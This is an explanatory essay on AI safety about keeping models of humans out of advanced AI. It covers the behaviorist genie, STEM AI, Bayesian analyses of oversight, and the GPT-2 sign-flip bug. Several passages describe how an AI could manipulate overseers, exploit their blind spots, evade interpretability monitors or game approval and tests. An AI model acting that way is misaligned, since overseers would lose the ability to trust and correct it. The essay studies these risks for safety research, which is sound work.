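# Arguments for keeping models of humans out of advanced AI systems

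## What a model of a human is and what withholding one means

In research on AI safety, a human model is any part of an AI system that predicts what people want, believe, approve of or do. Such models are common. A shopping site predicts a customer's next purchase, and a navigation app predicts how many drivers will take the motorway. Some researchers argue that developers should keep human models out of advanced AI systems, because a system that knew little about people could not plan to deceive, manipulate or exploit its overseers, the people who check, rate or correct it or can stop it. Others reply that oversight, feedback and explanation all require a system to understand people.

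The disagreement matters when developers decide how much each system should know about people. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may need to know almost nothing about them, while one that drafts contracts needs to know a good deal. Here, a system "knows" a fact about people if its outputs depend on that fact in a way that improves its predictions, which does not imply that the system is aware.

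### Kinds of human model

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term "human model" broadly. It includes any model that a system learns from what people say they want, how they behave or what they approve of, as well as models that imitate human thinking for some other purpose. These models differ greatly in what they can do, so it helps to divide them into kinds.

A behavioural model predicts what people do from their past responses, without representing their beliefs or goals. One of Kumar and Garrabrant's examples is a machine-learning model that takes a description of an outcome and predicts whether people would say yes or no to it. A developer could build a crude version by asking people to approve or reject a few thousand descriptions and fitting a statistical model to the answers. This model would not need to represent why anyone said no. It is much less clear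 whether a highly accurate version, covering every outcome one might describe, could work without representing those reasons.

A psychological model represents beliefs, goals or feelings and predicts behaviour from them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from a language model, a system that continues a piece of text. They gave a version of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, the start of a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. In the finished story, David has been pursuing the same job without Linda's knowledge, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to write the continuation, Claude has to model what Linda and David each believe, intend and desire.

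A model of a particular person is a human model fitted to one individual, such as a user or an overseer. Marks and colleagues give the example of a system that needs a model of Barack Obama to continue his speeches. Models of individuals can be behavioural or psychological. A behavioural model may be able to predict a commuter's trip tomorrow from the hours at which she boarded her train this month, without any information about why she travels.

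A trained system does not store these kinds in separate parts. Current systems are neural networks, layers of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training changes the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes, and that the network develops its own internal features in the process. Engineers do not write these features by hand, so they cannot simply delete a part labelled "psychology". Researchers sometimes find such features after training. Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues on features that respond strongly to text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When the researchers injected one of these features into the model's computation, the assistant began to show the corresponding behaviour. This is better evidence of psychological modelling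 than the story about Linda, since a fluent story might in principle come from imitating many similar stories.

### What people want and how they judge

Kumar and Garrabrant also roughly distinguish what people would want after thinking it through, which they may be unable to state, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it. These procedures, such as approval or what looks good to someone with limited time and information, are stand-ins for those wants. A system that gives people what they approve of has succeeded only to the extent that what they approve of is also what they would want on reflection.

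On this account, human models belong with the judging procedures. No data set records what people would want on reflection. A developer can collect ratings, purchases, votes and recorded statements, and a model fitted to those will predict more data of the same kinds. A system that "predicts what people want" therefore predicts how people express their wants under particular conditions.

The gap matters because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once someone optimizes for it. For example, a hospital under pressure to shorten its waiting list can remove names from the list instead of treating more patients. Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry about human models is that, in the same way, a system with a good model of approval may fit its outputs to approval at the expense of quality, which would make human checks on those outputs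 less informative.

The difference between what people approve and what they would want on reflection is clear enough in ordinary cases. An official who approves a bridge and later learns of a flaw in the design did not get what she wanted. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because we can only find out what someone would want on reflection through a further procedure, such as giving them more time, more information or a second opinion.

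### How developers train current systems, and where people come in

Developers build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the usual sequence as pre-training on large bodies of text, supervised fine-tuning on selected pairs of prompts and responses, and then reinforcement learning. A system can learn about people at every stage, in different ways and in very different amounts.

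In pre-training, the developer gives the network the beginning of a document and adjusts the network to better predict what comes next. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the document contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, and the network needs the method of long multiplication to continue it correctly. Similarly, a good prediction of how a quarrel on a web forum continues depends on the participants' goals, personalities and writing styles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports that the model's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and included general web content and human-generated text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also reports training on publicly available information from the internet. Pre-training can therefore supply behavioural and psychological models of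 people in general, along with models of any individual about whom enough text is public.

Supervised fine-tuning adds examples of good responses, from which the network learns, among other things, what people mean when they give an instruction.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The system produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the goal in a form close to this:

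$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

Here *q* is a question from a collection *D*, and *o* is an output that the system π, with adjustable connection strengths θ, produces in response. The reward is *r(o)*, and 𝔼 stands for the average over questions and outputs. Training adjusts θ to make the average reward as large as possible. In the formula, information about people can enter through the choice of questions in *D* and the scoring rule *r*.

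In human feedback training, *r* is a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings. People compare two answers and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. A reward model is therefore a human model, similar to the yes-or-no approval predictor. The system in training has no direct contact with the raters, but whatever raises the predicted rating shapes its behaviour. Anthropic describes crowd workers who select preferred responses, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data from reinforcement learning in the training corpus. This stage mostly conveys the taste of raters as a group, with little about any one of them and nothing about an overseer who never rated anything.

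For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check that compares the output with a reference answer, so nobody's opinion of the output affects the score. The check still depends on people, who chose the problems and supplied the answers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* counts reliance on human annotation as a limit on both this method and human feedback training. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about puzzles, which contain some information about their designers. Even so, problems and puzzles contain far less information about people than a reward model does. A book of algebra problems may reveal which tricks the examiner favours, but it reveals very little about how to persuade her to give a higher mark.

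Later training builds on pre-training and probably does not erase it. In Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues argue that later training mainly refines one of the many characters the network has learned to simulate, the helpful assistant. They are less confident that this account is complete, or that it will hold for systems given longer and more intensive later training.

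AI systems also receive information about people while in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now equip many systems with memory and a web browser. A system with those tools could look up a named overseer or keep notes on her from one session to the next. Information from use can also end up in training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card lists material that users provide or generate among the model's training data.

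### A transit network for a new city

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate the choice with an example in which developers ask an advanced AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. The developers are confident enough in the system's safety to try this, but not certain of it. So they start in a sandbox, a closed test environment, with data from an invented city, then use stranger invented data to see whether the system copes with unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence. A panel of human overseers must now decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

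The system could know a great many things about the people involved.

| Whom the knowledge concerns | Behavioural model | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | Trips between districts at each hour; how many passengers a higher fare or an extra change of trains drives away | Why some riders avoid an underpass at night; whether a late train annoys them more than a slow one |
| People in general | Walking speeds; how a crowd moves through a doorway; how often people misread a sign | How people form beliefs from charts and arguments; what they fear, trust or overlook |
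| Overseers | Which designs the panel approved or rejected before; how long it spends on each | What each member believes about trams, hopes to get from the project and tends not to check |

Any row can include models of particular people, such as a model of a single commuter built from travel card records, or a model of a named member of the panel built from the minutes of past meetings.

The system needs some of this knowledge. The network is for people to ride, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it seems difficult even to specify the task without modelling people at all. Without an estimate of demand, the system would have no sensible way to place a station. Knowledge of the overseers seems easier to leave out, since neither the soil nor the budget depends on which panel member skims the appendices. But the two kinds of knowledge are not fully separate. If one member always rejects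 stations without lifts, the system can learn from her record both what she objects to and that the city's residents need lifts.

Withholding a human model means preventing a system from developing some chosen part of what this table lists. Developers can attempt this at several points. They can choose different training material. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that an AI trained in a virtual environment that software generates from rules would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They can filter the material they have, as developers already do to reduce privacy violations and remove dangerous knowledge. They can keep facts from a finished system, such as by removing the panel's names and past decisions from the files it receives. Or they can restrict how a system models minds, as in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a proposed AI that models minds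 in no more detail than a permitted class of models allows.

A system may still form a model of people when information about them is withheld. A system that never sees a name, but sees which of its designs a panel rejected, has the beginnings of a model of how that panel behaves.

### The decision and what it turns on

The developers of the transit system have to decide early which of these models to withhold, because the choice affects the training data, the source of the reward and the tools. Kumar and Garrabrant treat human modelling as a single decision, arguing that developers should do it very well to the extent that it is a good idea and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one. The transit case suggests that developers can make separate decisions about different models. For example, they might give the system full data on riders and nothing about the panel.

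Withholding models of humans from a system may remove some risks and leave others. If the system has no model of its overseers, their approval may be better evidence that a design is good. The system may also be unable to plan to mislead them, if deception requires a model of the victim's mind. Whether it does can be tested. But a process that tries many designs and keeps the ones that score well could still find a misleading presentation without any knowledge of psychology. Experiments could measure how much more persuasive that presentation becomes when the system knows its reader. Training on human ratings may also reward the system for learning about the people who rate it.

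Developers have to weigh any gain in safety against what they would lose. Several methods of oversight rely on people judging a system's work, and a panel can hardly check a design that nobody has explained in terms it can follow. A system may need much the same knowledge to explain a design clearly as to explain it persuasively. If withholding all knowledge of humans would make oversight too difficult, the developers could withhold less, perhaps only the facts about individual members of the panel.

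They also need to know how long the system would stay ignorant of humans. A capable system might work out from rejected designs that somebody reads its proposals, and what that reader likes. A system first trained on trillions of words of human text would already have much of the knowledge in the table's middle row.

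## Who has proposed building AI without models of humans, and why

Much of the case for leaving human models out of AI has come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, described an AI that is allowed to model minds only in a restricted way. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, and Ramana Kumar gave more general reasons in 2019. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, assessed training a system only on science and mathematics. All of them accepted that such systems would be considerably less useful, and critics doubt that anyone would build them.

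### A genie that does not model minds

Yudkowsky's design, the behaviorist genie, appears on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists three ways of restricting such an AI. An oracle only answers questions. A known-algorithm AI rewrites itself very little or not at all, so its programmers mostly know how it works. A behaviorist genie models human minds in very limited ways or not at all, though it may understand matter extremely well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology.

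Arbital lists five aims for the restriction. The first is to keep the genie from manipulating its programmers. The second and third are to keep it from simulating a person in enough detail that the simulation could suffer, either when it predicts people or in its other internal processes. The fourth is to keep it from modeling alien civilizations or distant superintelligences. The fifth is to make it somewhat harder for the genie to improve itself, because it would be ignorant of minds, including AI minds.

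*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, an extract from a story Yudkowsky was writing in 2022, explains the worry behind the aim about aliens. An AI might consider the possibility that hostile aliens are running it inside a box and will punish it unless it influences its operators in a certain way. If the AI concluded that such boxes greatly outnumber real situations like its own, it might comply. An AI that never models other minds would not start reasoning this way.

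Yudkowsky saw two broad ways to build the genie. In one, the AI monitors its own thinking and, whenever a problem might become one about minds, hands it to a special class of permitted models. The AI would need to notice every such case, including predictions about things that people only partly affect, such as traffic at a junction, which depends on the width of the road and the drivers' impatience. The permitted models would have to be clearly too simple to amount to a person but still useful. Arbital allows one exception, a richer model of some of the programmers' intentions, as long as it is too limited to help the AI manipulate the programmers.

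The alternative is an AI that does not improve itself and whose builders have shaped all of its abilities, so that it is bad at modelling people. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI reasons about it, and they would never approve the subject of influencing programmers. Arbital notes that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI tried to open a new subject involving people every second. Neither version resembles how developers build AI now, since nobody approves a neural network's internal features one by one.

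In a comment on the Arbital article, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons for setting the idea aside. First, he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, since that would require extraordinary coordination and every reasonable alternative would have to fail first. Second, he doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could more or less control until it started to think about people. He thought such an AI would have a "super scary bug", a sign of a deeper fault that would cause trouble one way or another.

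An AI that would manipulate its programmers as soon as it learned how already has something wrong with its motives, and its ignorance only hides the problem. Christiano is surely right that ignorance is a poor substitute for good motives, but keeping an AI ignorant could still be a useful extra precaution for developers who are unsure whether its motives are good.

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky later explained that he was writing down principles for an AI that does a single bounded task without destroying the world. His list, which appears in a story, has more than a dozen principles, such as seeking adequate solutions instead of the best ones. Only one forbids modelling other minds in accurate detail, and he allows that the builders' attempt at it may fail. Another, "domaining", keeps the AI's reasoning about one field apart from its reasoning about others, so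 that it does not think about its operators while it works out how to build a molecular machine. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have expected that such an AI might have some simple model of its operators, and wanted to keep that model away from the engineering.

### What a bug can do with knowledge of people

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument from bugs rests on the idea that what an AI knows may affect how much trouble a hidden fault causes. They suppose that researchers have worked out in full how to make an AI safe, and that programmers then make ordinary mistakes in building it. A system's behaviour depends on what it knows, and a mistake changes that dependence. If the system knows a lot about what people want, its faulty behaviour may depend on that knowledge too, which Kumar and Garrabrant consider more dangerous. They would therefore like the system's knowledge to have little "mutual information"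 with human preferences, which means that someone who inspected that knowledge would learn little about what people prefer.

A bug can do damage by encoding the wrong values. Suppose developers intend to build an AI for one limited task but end up with one that pursues some goal without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant think an abstract goal, like solving puzzles, would be better in this case than one close to what people care about. Their toy example is an error that reverses the sign of the goal, so that the AI minimizes what it should maximize. A puzzle-solving AI with this error would avoid solving puzzles, while an AI with a full description of human values would aim at whatever people would hate most. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* similarly argues that reversing an AI's goal will not lead it to outcomes people consider worse than death if the AI does not contain the information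 needed to identify them.

Something similar, on a small scale, happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an experiment, with Christiano among its authors, in training the language model GPT-2 to continue texts in a given style, such as with positive sentiment. Raters saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. A reward model learned from 5,000 of these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to score well with the reward model. The training also included a penalty for straying too far from the original GPT-2, which kept the text natural. In simplified form, the goal was to maximize

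$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(o)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

As before, *r(o)* is the reward model's score for an output *o*. π with the subscript θ is the model in training, and π with the subscript 0 is the original GPT-2. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets how much weight that difference gets.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI, this alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the combined result still favoured natural language. In effect, the training maximized

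$$\mathbb{E}[\,-r(o)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that the raters would have scored as low as possible. The raters had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that, however innocuous the opening (Ziegler et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

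The episode supports Kumar and Garrabrant's argument in one respect. The reward model contained information about what people found most objectionable, and the bug made GPT-2 produce that kind of text. If the reward had come from an automatic check of multiplication, the same bug would have produced fluent wrong answers. On the other hand, GPT-2 was only writing text, and the fault was obvious. OpenAI suggested letting any rater halt a faulty training run, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. This would work well for a bug whose results every rater recognizes as bad, but would do little against one whose results look acceptable.

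A reward model can also go wrong without a mistake in the code. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model built from Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. It then preferred the harmful answer in 99% of medical test pairs, 97% of legal pairs and 83% of financial pairs, but in only 55% of pairs about relationships. Language models trained on the same medical pairs shifted much less by a somewhat different measure, favouring the harmful answer in 26% or 43% of financial pairs, depending on the training method. The results fit the worry that a model of human approval can turn into something like its reverse. However, the researchers tested small models and measured only preferences between written answers, so the results do not show what a system trained with such a reward model would do.

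Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could lead a system to do things its overseers would disapprove of, such as breaking into secure computers, hiding its activity or manipulating people. All of these are much easier with a good psychological model, which would help the system predict what mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would respond to it. Kumar and Garrabrant add that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system with accurate models of humans might produce one that uses those models to manipulate people.

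A reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's post objected with the example of a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will ever be solved, so that detectives can focus on those. It would be strange to warn the analyst that her model is close to one that plans the perfect crime. Her model gives one number for each crime and plans nothing, so the example shows that accurate predictions about people are not dangerous by themselves. But if a developer put the same predictions into a system that searches for plans and scores them partly on whether anyone objects, plans that nobody detects would tend to score well. Their claim is much more convincing for systems that plan than for behavioural models that only predict. By 2021 Garrabrant had come to mean by "close" mainly that an overseer who looked inside a system would find it hard to tell modelling from manipulation.

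Their last example of a risk from bugs is extortion by outsiders. If an AI accurately represents what people value and cares about it, someone who wants something from the AI can threaten those things, much as a kidnapper exploits a parent's love for a child. Another reader pointed out that this requires no bug, since anyone with goals can be threatened. That seems right, so careful programming would not remove the problem. Withholding knowledge of human values might remove it, but an AI with no concept of human welfare also has no reason of its own to protect it.

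### Minds inside the model

Two of Kumar and Garrabrant's other arguments depend on the possibility that a model of a person might resemble a person. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist only as computations. If a transit system simulated a frustrated commuter in enough detail, the simulation might really be frustrated. A system that compared a million timetables in this way might create and delete a million such commuters. This could happen even if the system worked as its developers intended and never harmed anyone outside the computer. The argument mainly concerns very detailed psychological models, since a table of how many people board at each station could not plausibly suffer.

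The other argument is that a system which predicts people may come to contain agents, parts that pursue goals of their own. People often choose actions for their expected results. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a system may have to search for strong moves itself, and to predict what a clever official will do, it may have to search for clever plans. Training favours whatever internal procedure predicts best, and some candidates are planners whose goals might differ from the developers'. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling makes this outcome only slightly more likely. One reason to agree is that search is also useful in many tasks that involve no people, so a system could develop planners without modelling humans.

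### The difficulties they concede

Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive. They concede that even abstract tasks contain some information about people, along with several other difficulties.

It is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Even if it can prove theorems or build objects atom by atom, people still have to use that ability to make the future better, and they may not use such a powerful tool well. It is also hard to tell such a system what to do, because written specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. A specification that asks only for the shortest average journey might produce a transit network that wheelchair users cannot enter. Researchers have therefore tried to let machines do more of the interpreting of requests, but it is hard to see how a machine could do this without modelling the people making the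 request. Finally, copying parts of human thinking may be the best way to perform some tasks, and those parts may contain a good deal of information about human preferences.

They nevertheless conclude that developers should probably make the all-or-nothing choice about human models when they first conceive of an approach. This makes sense for a system that has to work out what people want, since a mediocre model could cause it to make serious mistakes. But Kumar and Garrabrant's argument from bugs is a matter of degree, because a bug cannot misuse the knowledge that developers withhold, even if the system keeps other knowledge about people. In a 2021 conversation, Garrabrant went along with a suggestion to put human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10.

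The 2019 post also recommends promoting approaches that make advanced AI less likely to develop human models by default. It further recommends developing safety methods that require no human models, such as measures of a system's side effects or secure ways of containing it. If someone then built a highly capable AI that knew little about people, its developers could use these methods to make it safer without first teaching it about humans.

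### An AI trained only on science and mathematics

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a more specific design, which he calls STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a network, to make sure that the model was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger expects that such a model would be much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour.

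| Criterion | What it asks | Judgement on STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would we like a model that really tried to achieve the goal we train for? | Probably not, for the best possible STEM AI |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that tries to achieve that goal? | Unclear, though a lack of human models may help |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team that is ahead afford to train it without losing its lead? | Depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with areas such as language |
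| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do what people want advanced AI for? | Doubtful in general, but possibly very good for some purposes |

Hubinger argues that even a system that only solves equations could come into conflict with people, because a sufficiently good problem-solver would probably develop goals that are useful for solving almost any problem, such as acquiring more computing power. He hopes to prevent this by keeping the model's thinking inside the sandbox. However, a model that thinks only about science could still create another model that thinks about the outside world. Hubinger therefore suggests that developers either prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or make any such search "myopic", meaning that it considers only the immediate answer and not that answer's later consequences. He thinks either might be easier in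 a system that does not model people, since modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent itself.

In 2020, Hubinger could point to progress in theorem proving and protein folding as evidence that training on STEM problems alone could keep up. Developers have since trained general-purpose systems on mathematics with automatic checks, but they generally start from a network that has already learned from human text, so these systems' success is weak evidence for that claim.

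Hubinger is nonetheless optimistic about the uses of STEM AI. A system that solved protein folding or developed nanotechnology could cure major illnesses, and he thinks its economic benefits could exceed those of any other form of advanced AI. It might also give its developers a large enough lead to invest heavily in the safety of other systems.

His main objection is that STEM AI could not do this safety work itself. Making an AI do what people want partly requires understanding people, and the whole safety case for STEM AI rests on its not thinking about them. Hubinger notes that none of the other ten proposals has this limitation. In the worst case, STEM AI would produce technology that made advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be safe. He considers whether it could focus on technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (copying a human brain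 into a computer), but finds it quite unclear whether this is possible or would help.

### Who could afford to give up the performance

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later joined DeepMind, replied to Kumar and Garrabrant in 2019. He argued that we should accept that AI systems will have human models and work out how to deal with them. He thought a system without information about what people want would be much less useful, so withholding human models only makes sense where developers can accept worse performance. If several developers are competing to build the most useful system, a developer that leaves out human models will probably lose to one that keeps them, and the world would then have powerful AI with human models anyway.

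Shah saw two situations in which developers could do without models of humans. The first is strong global coordination, which he set aside because he guessed that Kumar and Garrabrant did not have it in mind. In the second, a single developer makes a sudden leap, and its AI helps it take control of how AI develops everywhere. The developer would then have plenty of time for research on human models, so there would be little need to do that research now. But before the developer had control, its AI would have to help carry out a plan to change the course of the whole world without being able to consider how society would respond. People would have to come up with the plan, and the AI could contribute only some narrow power, such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, but admitted that he had no strong argument for this beyond intuition.

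In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant answered that he thought it moderately likely that a very capable system working on something like physics would be significantly easier to make safe if it did not model humans. He saw a small but real chance that such systems could be enough to save the world. Most AI safety plans he knew of relied on models of humans in some way, and he thought this was plausibly a mistake. He thought the alternative deserved more attention, even though it would probably fail, because very few people were working on it.

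He also argued that the two approaches carry different risks. If a system learns to reason without human guidance, through trial and selection resembling evolution, it may reason in an alien way that people struggle to follow. If people guide its reasoning, the system learns a great deal about them, and its overseers may be unable to tell whether it is helping or manipulating them. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk is greater, but he argued that researchers who study both approaches have two chances of finding one that works.

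Shah accepted that the risks differ, and that guiding a system's reasoning gives it more information about people, but he still would not have put resources into avoiding human models. Considering the whole plan as well as its risks, he estimated that the approach based on human guidance was more than a hundred times as likely to work. This was a rough figure given in conversation. If it is right, the argument from neglect holds only if an extra researcher would improve the neglected approach's chances by a proportion more than a hundred times as large as they would the other approach's. That is conceivable when almost nobody works on the neglected approach, but it would stop being true well before the two fields were similar in size.

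Shah and Garrabrant disagreed much less about individual systems. Shah thought it was worth pushing AI towards tasks that need little human modelling, such as physics and engineering, and away from ones like sales and marketing. A company that wants an AI to design better train brakes loses little by keeping it ignorant of what its overseers believe and feel, but a company selling a general-purpose assistant loses much more, because customers want help with emails, contracts and arguments, and competitors will offer it.

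## What an overseer gains when the system does not know its overseer

A company that keeps a system ignorant of its overseers accepts a less useful system in the hope that its work will be easier to check. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant argued that an overseer's approval is better evidence of quality if the system could not aim at approval. In 2021, Garrabrant added that overseers who look inside a system may find it easier to tell whether it is thinking about people at all than whether its thoughts about them are honest.

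### What approval is worth

In the transit example, the panel has seen a design that looks good and must decide whether to trust it. *Thoughts on Human Models* compares this to marking a test. If a student studies past tests instead of the material, her mark reflects how good she is at passing tests, so a high mark is weaker evidence that she knows the subject. Similarly, a system with a model of the panel can tailor its design to what the panel will approve, so the panel's approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

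Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Write *G* for "the design is good" and *A* for "the panel approves it":

$$P(G \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(A \mid G)\,P(G) + P(A \mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system produces 1,000 candidate designs, of which 30% are good, and the panel passes 95% of the good ones, or 285. If the system knows nothing about the panel, perhaps 10% of the 700 bad designs, or 70, happen to look good enough to pass, so 285 of the 355 designs that pass, or 80%, are good. Now suppose the system knows what the panel tends to overlook and can make 90% of the bad designs pass. Then 630 bad designs pass along with the 285 good ones, and only 31% of the designs that pass are good. The panel has learned almost nothing, because it already knew that 30% of all the designs were good.

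Kumar and Garrabrant expect a design optimized for approval to be good in many respects, because people mostly approve of good designs. Problems arise when a design looks good but isn't, and they are worst when such a design is easier to produce than a good one. That is plausible for a transit plan, whose faults may take ten years to appear, but much less so for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, since faking one is about as hard as finding one.

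A system that had learned everything people want would not exploit the panel's blind spots, because people also want not to be fooled. But the panel would then be relying on the system to have learned that preference correctly, and it is checking the system's work because it is unsure whether the system has learned such things.

The comparison also assumes that both systems produce good designs equally often. A system that understands people might produce more of them. The post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* discusses a similar trade-off in tests of whether an AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds, which for the transit designs becomes

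$$\frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(\neg G \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid \neg G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the panel tells good designs from bad, and the second measures how often the system produces good ones. An increase in one can make up for a fall in the other. In the example, the system's knowledge of the panel cuts the first factor from 9.5 to about 1.06, so the system would have to produce good designs 79% of the time to bring the probability back to 0.80. If a system that does not know the panel produced good designs only 4.5% of the time, its approved designs would still be as trustworthy as those of a system that knows the panel and produces good designs 30% of the time.

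In his 2019 reply, Shah accepted that more independent checks make up for some of the usefulness a system loses without human models, but he thought they made up for only a little. The benefit looks larger in the illustrative numbers only because, in that example, knowing the panel raises the pass rate of bad designs from 10% to 90%. If it raised the rate only to 20%, an approved design would still be good with probability 0.67.

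The benefit comes from the system lacking information about how the panel judges, so it could keep most of its data on riders. Knowledge of people in general is harder to classify, because panel members misread charts in much the same ways as everyone else. A system with information about how people misread charts therefore has some information about the panel.

### Developers also select for designs that fool them

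If the panel finds a flaw, the developers will probably reject the design, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose flaws the panel does not notice, even if none of them models the panel. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop" optimization. In "in-loop" optimization, the system searches for outputs that its human model predicts people will approve. They consider outer-loop optimization weaker because it selects less often.

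Counting the rounds supports them, but what the developers do between rounds also matters. Suppose they discard each rejected design and have the system produce a new one from scratch. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example of this case. Developers have a list of training methods, 90% of which produce misaligned AIs, and a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. If they discard every AI that fails and train another by a method picked at random, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many failed before it. If they instead train the AI to pass the test, and it can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, the chance is about 10%.

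The post compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Bob puts the phrase on a poster and waits round the corner, so people who speak no French look up the translation before they reach him.

By the same reasoning, a panel that rejects 50 new designs and approves the next can still be 80% confident that the approved design is good, as long as the panel knows that 30% of the system's designs are good. In practice the panel would be unsure of this figure, and every rejection would be a reason to lower it. Suppose the panel thinks it equally likely that half of the system's designs are good or that only a tenth are. If the panel approves the first design it sees, that design is good with probability 0.80. If it rejects five and approves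 the sixth, the probability is 0.58. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes this point about training methods, which all come from the same community and are likely to share its mistakes.

Developers who debug a system often keep most of the rejected design and fix what the panel complained about. A bad design may then come back looking better but with the same hidden fault. The table shows an extreme case, again with illustrative numbers, in which revisions change only how a design looks. Each new version gives a bad design another 10% chance of passing and a good design another 95% chance.

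| Versions the panel is willing to review | Bad designs that eventually pass | Probability that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.40 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.32 |

After 22 versions, the panel's approval is about as unreliable as it was when the system knew how to fool it. Actual debugging should do less damage, because it also removes real faults and because a panel that remembers earlier versions may become suspicious. Even in this extreme case, the developers would need 22 reviews, which could take years, while a system with an accurate model of the panel could test 22 presentations of a bad design on that model before anyone saw the first. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore seem right that selection inside the system is the greater danger. The developers can also limit their own selection, for example by starting again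 after two or three failed revisions or by saving a fresh panel for the final check.

### Detecting any thought about people

Garrabrant said in 2021 that the 2019 post had left out what he now considered the strongest reason to avoid human models. He assumes that overseers will have tools that show, at least roughly, what a system is reasoning about. If the system's task has nothing to do with people, overseers can treat any reasoning about people as a warning and stop the system. If the task does involve people, overseers have to work out whether the system is using its knowledge to help or to manipulate, and the reasoning may look almost the same in both cases.

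The argument depends on manipulation being much harder to recognize than the subject of a thought. Garrabrant guessed that 20 years of serious work might allow researchers to distinguish a superintelligent system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate people from one modelling them for legitimate reasons.

Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He had in mind methods such as training a system on situations designed to make it misbehave, looking for a neuron that is active during deception, and checking what the system would have done in other circumstances. If these methods together catch most manipulation, keeping the system ignorant of its overseer helps much less.

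Overseers would also have to decide what counts as thinking about people. A system that knows nothing about humans might still reason about agents in general, and could attack whoever is running it without knowing they are human. Garrabrant found this kind of reasoning less worrying than reasoning about people, but still dangerous. Shah thought that developers who keep models of humans out of a system should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. Doing so might rule out a good deal of economics and computer security, and Garrabrant was not sure that a very powerful system could work without such reasoning.

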